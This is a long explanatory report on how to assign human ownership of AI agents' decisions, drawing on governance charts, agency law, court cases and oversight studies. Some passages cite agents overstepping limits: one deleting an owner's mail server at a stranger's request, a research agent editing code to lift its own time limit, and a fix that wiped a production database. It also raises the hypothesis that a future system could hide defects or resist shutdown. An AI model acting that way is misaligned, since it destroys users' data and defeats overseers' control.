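# Who owns an AI agent's decisions: task, configuration, policy or outcome

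## What it means to own what an agent does

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that plans and takes actions through tools to reach a goal. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. A tool is anything the software can operate, such as a web search, a database, a mail account or a command line. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) add persistent memory and self-correction to the definition in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. These let an agent continue after a mistake without waiting for a person.

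Building and using an agent involves four roles. A developer trains the model, a platform provider turns it into an agent product, a deployer puts the product into use, and a user gives it a task. These roles can all belong to one company or be split among four.

When an employee does a job badly, somebody can ask that employee why. When an agent does, one person may have set the goal, another written the instructions and a colleague in another department fixed the spending limit, without any of them choosing the action that went wrong. An owner is the named person who must explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences within an organisation. The hard part is deciding what that person owns. It could be a single decision, a whole task, a version of the agent, a set of rules or a kind of result, and each choice tends to lead to a different person.

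### One run, counted

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the 2025 design of the research feature in Claude, the company's AI model. A user types a question, and a lead agent plans an approach. It saves the plan to memory because a long run can exceed the amount of text the model can hold at once. The lead agent then creates sub-agents to handle parts of the task, giving each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its work. The sub-agents search the web, assess the results and search again. They send their findings to the lead agent, which either writes an answer or creates more sub-agents. A final agent adds citations before the user receives the answer.

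A sub-decision is one choice an agent makes on the way to a goal, such as a tool call, a change of plan or a hand-off. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of several suppliers. Anthropic's instructions to the lead agent suggest two to four sub-agents for a comparison, with ten to fifteen tool calls each. If three sub-agents make twelve calls each, that is 36 sub-decisions. The plan, the number of sub-agents to create, the three hand-offs to them, the choice to stop searching and the hand-off to the citation agent bring the total to 43. This count is low because it leaves out every choice about which search result to trust. The user made only the decision to ask. For complex research, the instructions allow more than ten sub-agents, which at twelve calls each would make more than a hundred tool calls.

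Small choices like these can spoil a result. In an early version of the system, a lead agent gave its sub-agents the vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One sub-agent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. No person chose the year 2021, and nobody could have listed the agents' choices beforehand, because two runs from the same question can take different paths and both be valid.

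Programming work shows a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). A typical session had four turns, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. The average rose to about sixteen when Claude made most of the planning decisions, so the number of choices grows as the person's share of them shrinks. These figures probably overstate human involvement, because the study left out runs with no person at the keyboard. An extreme case is the July 2026 intrusion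 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators there reconstructed roughly 17,600 agent actions, according to DeBardeleben's *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026).

### Four meanings of "responsible"

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a collection of case studies of agents that went wrong, describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or agreement. The candidates for blame are the person who asked, the agent that obeyed, the owner who had not configured access controls, and the developers of the underlying framework, who had given the agent unrestricted use of the command line. All of them contributed, but each is "responsible" in a different sense.

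Authority to act is permission. The person who made the request had no permission from the owner, but the agent was technically able to comply. Authority can be limited in scope and time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes giving agents verifiable identities, gives the example of Alice, who lets her trading agent trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. When the permission lapses, Alice still owns the agent, because ownership ties it to the human who answers for it, while delegation only gives it a temporary right to act.

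The duty to do the work belongs to whoever carries it out. Software can have this duty in the ordinary sense of the word, as the agent did when it did the deleting.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates accountability for the result from answerability, which a good record of who decided what can provide. Accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy or a sanction. The paper argues that without this possibility, naming someone as accountable is only decorative.

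Legal liability is what a court or a statute can impose. It often falls on an organisation, which can owe damages even when no single employee did anything very wrong. An employee can also lose a job over a failure for which no court would award damages. DeBardeleben points out that liability affects the agent only indirectly, through the deployer's or vendor's choices about how to run it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with the work, whether the recipient is a human or an AI. Work and authority pass easily down a delegation chain, the sequence of hand-offs from the person who set the goal to the software that acted. Accountability is harder to pass on. An organisation can and should record which sub-agent received which duty, but the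 last person in the chain still bears the consequences.

### One name in every row

Companies already use RACI charts to settle who answers for what. The chart lists tasks down the side and people across the top, and marks who is Responsible (does the work), Accountable (answers for it), Consulted and Informed. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* permits only one A in each row, because making two people accountable for a task can lead to arguments and making nobody accountable can leave it undone, according to the Project Management Institute's *Stakeholder Management and RACI* (2026).

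Apple coined a blunter term, the directly responsible individual (DRI), for the one person who is ultimately accountable for a project but need not do the work personally. The software company GitLab adopted the idea and, according to its *Making Decisions*, assigns a DRI to each decision. GitLab's *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)* says that DRIs don't have to explain their decisions to colleagues, because people who must explain too much start to run projects in secret. But the DRI is usually the person who takes the blame if things go wrong. GitLab's example is Scott Forstall, whom Apple forced out after he refused to sign an apology for its faulty Maps app. The owner of an agent's work needs to both explain decisions and bear the consequences.

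The Project Management Institute has extended the chart to agents. In its sample, an agent drafts a weekly update and flags sensitive content, so it gets the R for those tasks. The project manager gets the A in every row, including a new one for unexpected behaviour by the agent. Nothing goes out until the manager approves it. This approval is a checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person says yes.

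The sample has four rows. The supplier comparison would need 43, and nobody could write them in advance because the decisions arise during the run. The one-owner habit rests on the assumption that there are few decisions, each made by an identifiable person at an identifiable moment. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, calls the failure of that assumption "decision diffusion". Older governance methods are built for a bounded event, in which inputs arrive, a rule or model processes them, and an output leaves. A run with several agents is a branching graph of delegated sub-decisions, each with its own inputs and outputs, and the whole graph produces the result. Hu and colleagues see the same assumption in existing work on accountability, and add that parts that each passed their own safety review can cause harm in combination.

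Solozobov's argument is analytical, and he limits it to systems in which agents delegate to other agents. A single agent with a fixed set of steps may fit a RACI chart quite well.

### Many hands

The difficulty is older than software. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or everyone collectively. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to judge each person by what they caused and whether they acted freely.

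Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) argues that a person in a large organisation is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission helped cause it and neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses it. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is not a valid excuse, because it would clear every participant in turn. Ignorance fails as an excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. An oil executive can be responsible for a drilling crew's slip without having foreseen that particular slip, if he should have known that slips of that kind were likely. The same standard suits agents well, because a person who releases an agent cannot foresee every tool call but can reasonably be expected to know what sorts of mistake it makes.

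Thompson concedes that judging individuals has a limit. The damage from an oil spill or a banking crisis exceeds the sum of the individual faults. He proposes appointing overseers in advance to monitor an organisation's structure and change it, or recommend changes, where needed. If they neglect that job, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. The overseers must be well informed, and independent so that nobody can pressure them. These requirements conflict because the people who know an organisation best tend to depend on it.

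In Thompson's account of many hands, the contributors are all people, and an inquiry can ask each of them what they knew and whether they could have refused, but most contributors in a delegation chain are software. Human organisations also have a chain of command that determines who is ultimately answerable, as Solozobov observes, whereas a lead agent has nominal authority over its sub-agents and can see little of their reasoning. Thompson's tests can therefore apply only to the people involved in the run and their decisions about the goal, the version of the agent and the limits on it.

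### Why the agent is not the owner

The Project Management Institute advises against naming the agent itself as the owner. So does the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who in *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)* cites a 1979 IBM training slide, according to which a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. The claim about accountability has held up better than the rule against management decisions. Tomašev and colleagues note that ride-hailing companies already let software allocate work and set performance measures.

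DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that accountability influences people before they act, because they know they may face consequences later. An agent has no career or professional standing to lose, and prison cannot deter it. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off after a failure, which may prevent the next one, but this gave the agent no stake in avoiding the failure that has already happened. The agent also has no assets with which to compensate anyone. Sanctions fall on the people and organisations around it, sometimes on a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. This argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

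Future systems might come to care about their continued operation or reputation, and penalties might then deter them. DeBardeleben accepts this possibility but doubts that it would help, because a system with something to protect also has a reason to hide its defects or resist shutdown.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law should act on AI systems directly, because agents make innumerable decisions that no human conceives of or reviews, and penalties on humans alone will leave gaps. But it is hard to identify which system to penalize when agents can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear. The authors propose the "A-corp", a legal entity run by AI systems that could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A digital certificate would mark every action that legally counts as the A-corp's. The AI systems in charge would need its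 money and computing power to pursue their goals, so paying damages would make those goals harder to achieve, and badly governed A-corps would eventually run out of resources.

This would supply the missing assets, but its deterrent effect depends on a forecast about which A-corps survive in the long run, and that does little for people harmed in the meantime. The proposal would also require each A-corp to have identifiable human owners, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted, though someone would still have to define what those humans own.

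### Five things a person could own

An organisation could name an owner for every sub-decision an agent makes. The strictest version puts a checkpoint before each one, although people can review only so much. The organisation could instead hold the person who assigns a task responsible for whatever the agent does to complete it. It could name an owner for a configuration, which is one released version of an agent, including its model, instructions, tools, permissions and memory settings. It could name an owner for a policy, which is the set of rules for which actions an agent may take, within what limits, and when it must ask. Or it could name an owner for a class of outcome, such as loss of customer data, whichever agent or task produced it.

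Policy and outcome class are easy to confuse, but Alice's trading agent shows the difference. Suppose the agent follows every rule, making a $40,000 trade within the permitted hours, and loses nearly all of it. The owner of the policy must say whether the $50,000 limit was defensible given what people knew when they set it. The owner of trading losses must explain and repair the loss, and cannot excuse it by saying the agent stayed within its limit. If the agent instead makes a $60,000 trade and earns a profit, the owner of the policy must explain why the policy failed, but the owner of trading losses has no loss to answer for. People set a policy before the agent acts. They can also name the owner of an outcome class by then, but what that owner must answer for depends on what happens afterward.

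| Unit of ownership | Question its owner must answer | Settled before or after the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Why was this particular step acceptable? | Before, if a person approves each step |
| Task | Was this a sound job to give an agent, and is the result good enough? | Before, when someone sets the goal; the check on the result comes after |
| Configuration | Was this version of the agent fit for the use it was released for? | Before, at release |
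| Policy | Were these the right limits, and did they hold? | Before, when the rules take effect |
| Outcome class | Why did this kind of result occur, and what will put it right, whatever the rules said? | After, once the result is in |

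## The case for a human owner of every decision

When an agent turns down a loan application, the applicant wants to know why. Even if the lender can show that the agent passed its tests and is nearly always right, the applicant still can't tell whether this refusal was a mistake. A court that hears the complaint also has to judge that refusal on its own facts. On this view, somebody must be able to explain each decision, and it has to be a person because a record cannot correct a mistake or face a penalty for it.

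The World Economic Forum (2026) suggests that company boards run a "synthetic subpoena" drill, in which directors require management to defend one of an agent's high-stakes decisions as if a court had asked about it. Managers should be able to trace the decision back to defined objectives and to something a human intended.

### The panel's advice

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of AI specialists whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe wrote up the replies. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 21 of the 29 experts who responded (72%) agreed, including 17% who strongly agreed. Another 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral.

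Many in the majority worried that agents would give people an excuse to avoid responsibility. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore thinks that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to do this. He sums up the result as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Amit Shah, who runs the company Instalily.ai, calls the autonomous decision maker "a governance fiction" that permits "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Naming a human owner for every decision in advance would make responsibility harder to avoid.

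The four authors recommend naming "a human accountable for every decision." They argue that regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible and are unlikely to accept an agent in that role. But the experts voted on a different proposition. Someone can agree that an agent is not a decision maker and still think that a person should own the whole task, or the limits on it, rather than each decision.

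The next recommendation, "Govern the system, not the agent", spreads responsibility over the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who defined its use. As SmarterArticles observes, this is in tension with the advice to name one person, and naming someone is much easier than setting up a working arrangement among several organisations. The two are compatible if an inquiry starts with the named person and the others share the consequences. That person would then need a way to get answers from the developer, which being named does not provide.

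Among the dissenters, Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed that governance must fail when it treats agents as autonomous. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management took a middle position. She would not treat agents as autonomous decision makers where the stakes are high, but thinks doing so "may be just fine" elsewhere. If she is right, the recommendation should not cover every decision. BCG reports a separate survey of executives in which 69% agreed that holding agents accountable requires new management approaches, though this doesn't mean they want a human owner for every decision.

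### What reading every step would cost

A person can own an agent's decision in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, a company could print one manager's name beside every entry in the agent's log, and the manager would learn of a decision only when somebody complained about it. This takes little effort, but it amounts to owning the whole run rather than each decision. In the strong sense, the owner reviews each decision before it takes effect and can stop it. Only strong ownership gives a court a person who had a reason for the decision when it was made.

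As an invented but plausible example of the work the stronger version would take, suppose a customer-service agent handles 1,000 tickets a day and makes 20 tool calls on each. Counting only the tool calls, that is 20,000 sub-decisions a day. Reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. If the agent has to stop for review at only one call in 100, the review would take 100 minutes a day.

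Reviewing only one call in 100 is less work, but nobody reads the other 99. Suppose the agent takes 20,000 steps a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong, which makes about 20 errors. If the reviewer reads a random sample, it will contain one of those errors roughly every five days.

Longer runs are more likely to contain an error. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that a run of 2,000 steps contains no error is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. This assumes that errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster, since an agent that misreads its instructions early on will keep acting on the misreading. At the same average error rate, clustering would leave more runs free of errors and put more errors into the rest. Agents also catch some of their own mistakes, so a run with an error in it has not necessarily failed.

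The same arithmetic also slightly strengthens the case for a human owner of every decision. Reviewing every step looks unworkable, but a long run will usually contain at least one step that somebody may later have to explain.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and conclude that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action. They also think a chance to intervene is of little use unless the reviewer knows what the system can and cannot do, sees what it is doing, and has real control over it, all in time to act. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. A reviewer with 30 seconds would see only a small change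 to a number in a file, and to recognize the problem would have to know that a person had set that number on purpose.

### What people do when an agent asks

For a long time, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably for harmless commands that an attentive user would also approve, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

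A better test is whether people refuse a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more other requests.

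Anthropic had a reason to publish the result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace these requests by default on most of its subscription plans. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

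Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the approvals may not explain the gap.

If the 21 reviewers in the ticket example did no better than the testers, they would stop about three of the day's 20 errors in 167 hours of reading. They might well do worse, since an ordinary mistake is harder to spot than a plainly dangerous command.

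Many users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

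Human involvement also falls as tasks get more complex. On Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents, a person had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it sells the agents such a rule would slow down, but its figures do show what happened when approval was the default.

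### Why approvers give way

Automation bias is the habit of accepting what a machine proposes, even against the evidence. Researchers studied it well before agents existed, mostly in people using software that gives advice. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, gave some of them AI recommendations, and randomly varied the AI's quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time and effort on the résumés and were less likely to accept its recommendations automatically.

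This suggests that approvers get worse as agents get better, which is a problem for anyone who relies on approval. Passi and Singh expect the same with agents, because long stretches of correct work make people complacent. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that adding a person made people more willing to use automated decisions and made those decisions less accurate.

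A defender of individual ownership can answer that the testers and recruiters had little to lose, and that an owner whose job depends on the decision might read more carefully. None of these studies tested that. But fear of consequences can also make people defer to the software. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who treats the software's recommendation as the default and has something to lose by departing from it. Its examples are a judge who is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment and a doctor who fears the consequences of departing from the recommended procedure. An approver who wrongly blocks an agent has visibly made their own choice, while one who clicks "yes" has gone along with the system like everyone else. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports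 growing evidence that people who work with AI feel less responsible for the results.

An approver also cannot always explain what they approved. Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, describes a study at a large fashion company in which employees accepted advice more often from a model they could not interpret than from one they could. Someone who approved an agent's action in the same way, without understanding the reasoning behind it, could show a court that they had signed off but could give little reason for doing so.

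### Fewer checkpoints

People do read some requests. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. Still, a single plan covers a lot of work, and users can compare it with what they wanted.

The natural response to the arithmetic is to keep human approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions. Walsh's answer to the panel suggests the same approach, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers are using. Passi and Singh also want deliberate points of friction, placed so that they don't overwhelm the user.

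In a sample of nearly a million tool calls on its programming interface, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, close to the one in 100 in the ticket example. At that rate, the customer-service agent would stop for approval 160 times a day, which would require 80 minutes of review. But nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where people can undo a great deal. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. If the agent ends each ticket with an email, it takes at least 1,000 irreversible actions a day, and reading them all takes more than eight hours. One full-time employee could do that, but would probably be paying much less attention by the nine-hundredth email.

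A selective scheme also depends on recognising dangerous actions beforehand, including those that look like routine maintenance. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes one such action, a fix in a test environment that deleted the live database and backups of the car-rental platform PocketOS.

The person who decides which of an agent's actions need approval is often not the person who approves them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision that its developer can make separately from its capability. They describe five levels, defined by the user's role, from operating the agent to observing it. For Claude Code, Anthropic wrote more than twenty default rules about what the automated check should block, including mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs and releasing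 software to production. Users can edit the rules, and a customer's administrators can fix the approval mode for the whole company.

Individual users set their own limits on an agent's autonomy. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the agent run unattended on all his own code but goes back to checking each comment before it goes out when the agent reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. He sets the limit by who would be affected, which he could not have learned from a general list of dangerous commands.

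The agent also affects which steps a human owns, because when it fails to stop and ask, it has in effect decided that no human will own that step. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex work it stops more often than users interrupt it. About 11% of its stops are to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

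In *When the machine should stop and call a human*, Bolling (2026), who founded an investor-relations company, thinks companies have given the technology more thought than the human role. She says they have spent little time settling which decisions should stay human, and when a person must take part rather than just be notified. Shrenik Jain, a regional chief information officer at Siemens, is less concerned. He told Computer Weekly that companies can do away with low-level human decisions below certain thresholds, because most of the automated ones will be right even if some are wrong. He also said that humans are always accountable. But no human approved the wrong decisions that fall below the threshold. A customer who receives one can still demand an explanation, and the only person with a choice of their own to explain is whoever set the threshold.

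## The person who assigns the task as owner

If the task is the unit of ownership, the person who assigns it answers for everything the agent does to complete it, including any work it passes to sub-agents. This person picks the goal, decides that an agent is fit to pursue it, and starts the run at a time that can be logged. They can later explain these choices.

Making the person who assigns the task the owner requires far fewer owners than putting a person behind every decision. The supplier comparison involved 43 sub-decisions but only one request, and whoever made the request knows what the comparison was for and can tell whether the result is useful. They also stand to gain from it. A person who chooses to work through someone else and keeps the benefits has a weak case for refusing the foreseeable losses. Merchants and employers have worked under similar rules for centuries.

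### The law of agency

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main US rules on agency. An agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person accepts. The law calls this second person an agent, but this report uses "legal agent" to avoid confusion with AI agents.

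Actual authority covers what the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Apparent authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that someone has authority. The principal may then have to honour a deal they never permitted. Suppose a restaurant owner tells her manager to spend no more than $2,000 a month on wine, and he orders $3,000 worth from a supplier who has dealt with him for years. The supplier can probably make her pay, because she put him in the job and never told the supplier about the limit. If she dismisses him, his apparent authority lasts until the supplier has reason to doubt it.

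An employer is also liable for torts (civil wrongs, such as careless injury) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer at all. A delivery driver who hits a cyclist on his round is within the scope, but he probably isn't if he hits one while using the van to move a friend's furniture.

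A legal agent may appoint a subagent to do part of the work only with actual or apparent authority, and officials often face tighter limits on delegating public powers. A legal agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If a letting agent hires someone to collect rents and that person keeps the money, the landlord can claim it from the letting agent.

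Subagency is the closest legal match to a delegation chain, but every party in a subagency can be sued. Software can't be, so responsibility in a chain of software passes up to the first person, who is the one who set the task.

### Software as an instrument

The Restatement's commentary does not treat a computer program as a legal agent. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the commentary's description of programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The commentary puts animals and inanimate objects in the same group, citing a case about a dog used as a dangerous weapon in a robbery. But its description of programs applies only "at present", and Powell argues that the law should now recognise autonomous systems as persons.

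Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to equate AI agents with legal agents, because software cannot consent to a relationship and is not deterred by the penalties that agency law uses to keep people within their instructions. A legal agent who exceeds their authority can become personally liable for the deal, lose pay they have earned or owe punitive damages. Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Kolt (2026) also uses it to identify problems, among them loyalty and discretion, but doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale.

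Desai and Riedl are more hopeful because an agent usually needs another company's cooperation to do anything in the market. It cannot buy blueberries online unless the shop's software accepts the order, and the shop can demand proof of who the buyer is and what they have authorised. A broker's system could reject Alice's $60,000 trade for lack of such proof, while agency law does less to stop a human trader beforehand. The protection is weaker when no outside company is involved, as when an agent with command-line access deletes its user's files.

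Laws on electronic transactions hold people to what their software does without settling whether software can be a legal agent. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no one knew of or reviewed what the programs did. The Act treats these electronic agents as automated tools, despite the name.

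The United Nations trade-law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which countries can choose to enact, and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The parties can agree on whose action an automated system's output counts as. If they have not, it counts as the action of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected or the person did not know about the system's individual operations. The Model Law concerns the output on which the other party might rely, so a business that deals with somebody's agent does not have to find a human behind each step.

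The guide separates attribution from liability. Attribution identifies the person behind an output, and other law determines what that person owes. To find the person with the strongest link to an action, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The guide does not rank these factors, and they may identify different people. For example, an employee might start the run for the company's benefit, on settings that the IT department chose. Legislation is likely to take time, so the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* is a joint project with UNCITRAL to draft terms that businesses could use in the meantime.

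### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to disclaim responsibility for its own chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid $1,630.36 for return flights, and applied for the reduction within a week of booking. Air Canada refused, although an employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

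Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the fare paid and the bereavement rate, plus interest and fees. California's AB 316 rules out a defence similar to Air Canada's.

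The ruling supports the idea that somebody answers for what software tells people, but it complicates the idea that this is whoever assigned the task. Moffatt typed the question, so if every request counted as a task and whoever made it owned the result, Moffatt would own the chatbot's wrong answer, which is absurd. The sensible reading is that Air Canada had given the chatbot the standing job of answering customers, and Moffatt was one of those customers. Similarly, whoever put the agent on the queue would own the 1,000 support tickets a day. But that person does not see the individual requests, and owning a standing job of that size is close to owning the agent.

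The case is also narrow. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which required him to conclude that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. The order named only the company, leaving Air Canada to decide which of its employees, if any, should answer for the mistake.

### Work down the chain, reports up it

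Agency law assumes that an agent can tell the principal what a subagent did. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way for AI agents to do the same.

The delegator, a person or an agent, first divides the task into parts with results that somebody can check precisely. If a part is still too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator divides it again. This suits programming, where automated tests can check a small piece of code. In the supplier comparison, one sub-agent could look up each company's delivery times and another could check them against the companies' own pages. The final recommendation is harder to split because it depends on how much the user cares about price compared with speed.

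The terms of each hand-off set out the role, the resource limits, how often to report, and how the delegator will verify the work. An agent passes on only the permissions needed for that part of the task, so a sub-agent that looks up delivery times does not receive the company's payment details.

Suppose agent A hands a task to B, and B hands part of it to C. A usually cannot watch C directly, because it has no agreement with C and B may keep its supplier's identity private. B therefore checks C's work and writes a short report, which might include a quality score and the computing power used. B signs the report cryptographically and sends it to A with its own results. A checks B's part of the work, and then checks that B verified C's part properly. An outside body could certify B's methods to give A some reason to trust them.

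Liability follows the same route. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B under the agreement between A and B, and B claims from C under the agreement between B and C. B cannot avoid liability to A by blaming C, which is the same principle as the subagency rule.

The signature shows that B wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since, but B can still be wrong about C's work. This is more likely if both run on the same model, because B may then miss the kinds of mistake that C makes. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the wider danger that many agents relying on a few models could fail together. They also accept that some errors come to light only long after the task is marked complete.

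### Who pays when an agent assumes liability

The person at the top of a long chain cannot reasonably be expected to audit an agent five hand-offs away. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance by contract at which an agent must either assume full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Assuming liability in effect insures the user against the failure of any sub-agent.

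Suppose a user's assistant asks an events agent to organise a conference, and the events agent tries to delegate the catering to another company's agent. At a firebreak, the events agent's side would either guarantee the catering or ask the user to approve the new arrangement. A user who agrees has made a real decision about the risk, one much easier to understand than a tool call. The benefit would fade if such requests came often, as with any checkpoint.

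A more basic difficulty with assuming liability is that an agent has no money, so somebody else, most likely its supplier or an insurer, has to make the promise on its behalf. Tomašev and colleagues also propose a bond. The agent's side deposits money before work begins, and the task counts as successful unless the delegator objects within a set period and deposits a matching sum. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. The bond does not cover errors found after the period ends, though they still damage the agent's reputation.

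A bond covers only the amount deposited. If the events agent's supplier deposits $1,000 and the failed catering costs the user $40,000, the other $39,000 has to come from the supplier's own funds or its insurance, or the user loses it. A firebreak also works only between separate parties. Anthropic runs the lead agent and all the sub-agents in its research system, so a claim by one agent against another would only move money between Anthropic's own accounts. The user would benefit only if Anthropic itself took responsibility for the result.

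Such guarantees would also cost money. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury, with poorer users left to rely on unverified work, and they call for a minimum standard that nobody can skip to save time or money.

### What users have already accepted

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Providers generally let users own what the tools produce, and in return make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. GitHub's terms make the user fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, use of the service is "solely at your own risk", and the company's total liability is capped at the greater of $100 or an amount based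 on what the customer has paid.

Some of the terms also require users to protect the provider. Replit's customers must compensate it for losses from their use of the platform, and Cursor's users must defend its maker against claims arising from unauthorised use or breaches of the law. OpenAI does offer business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

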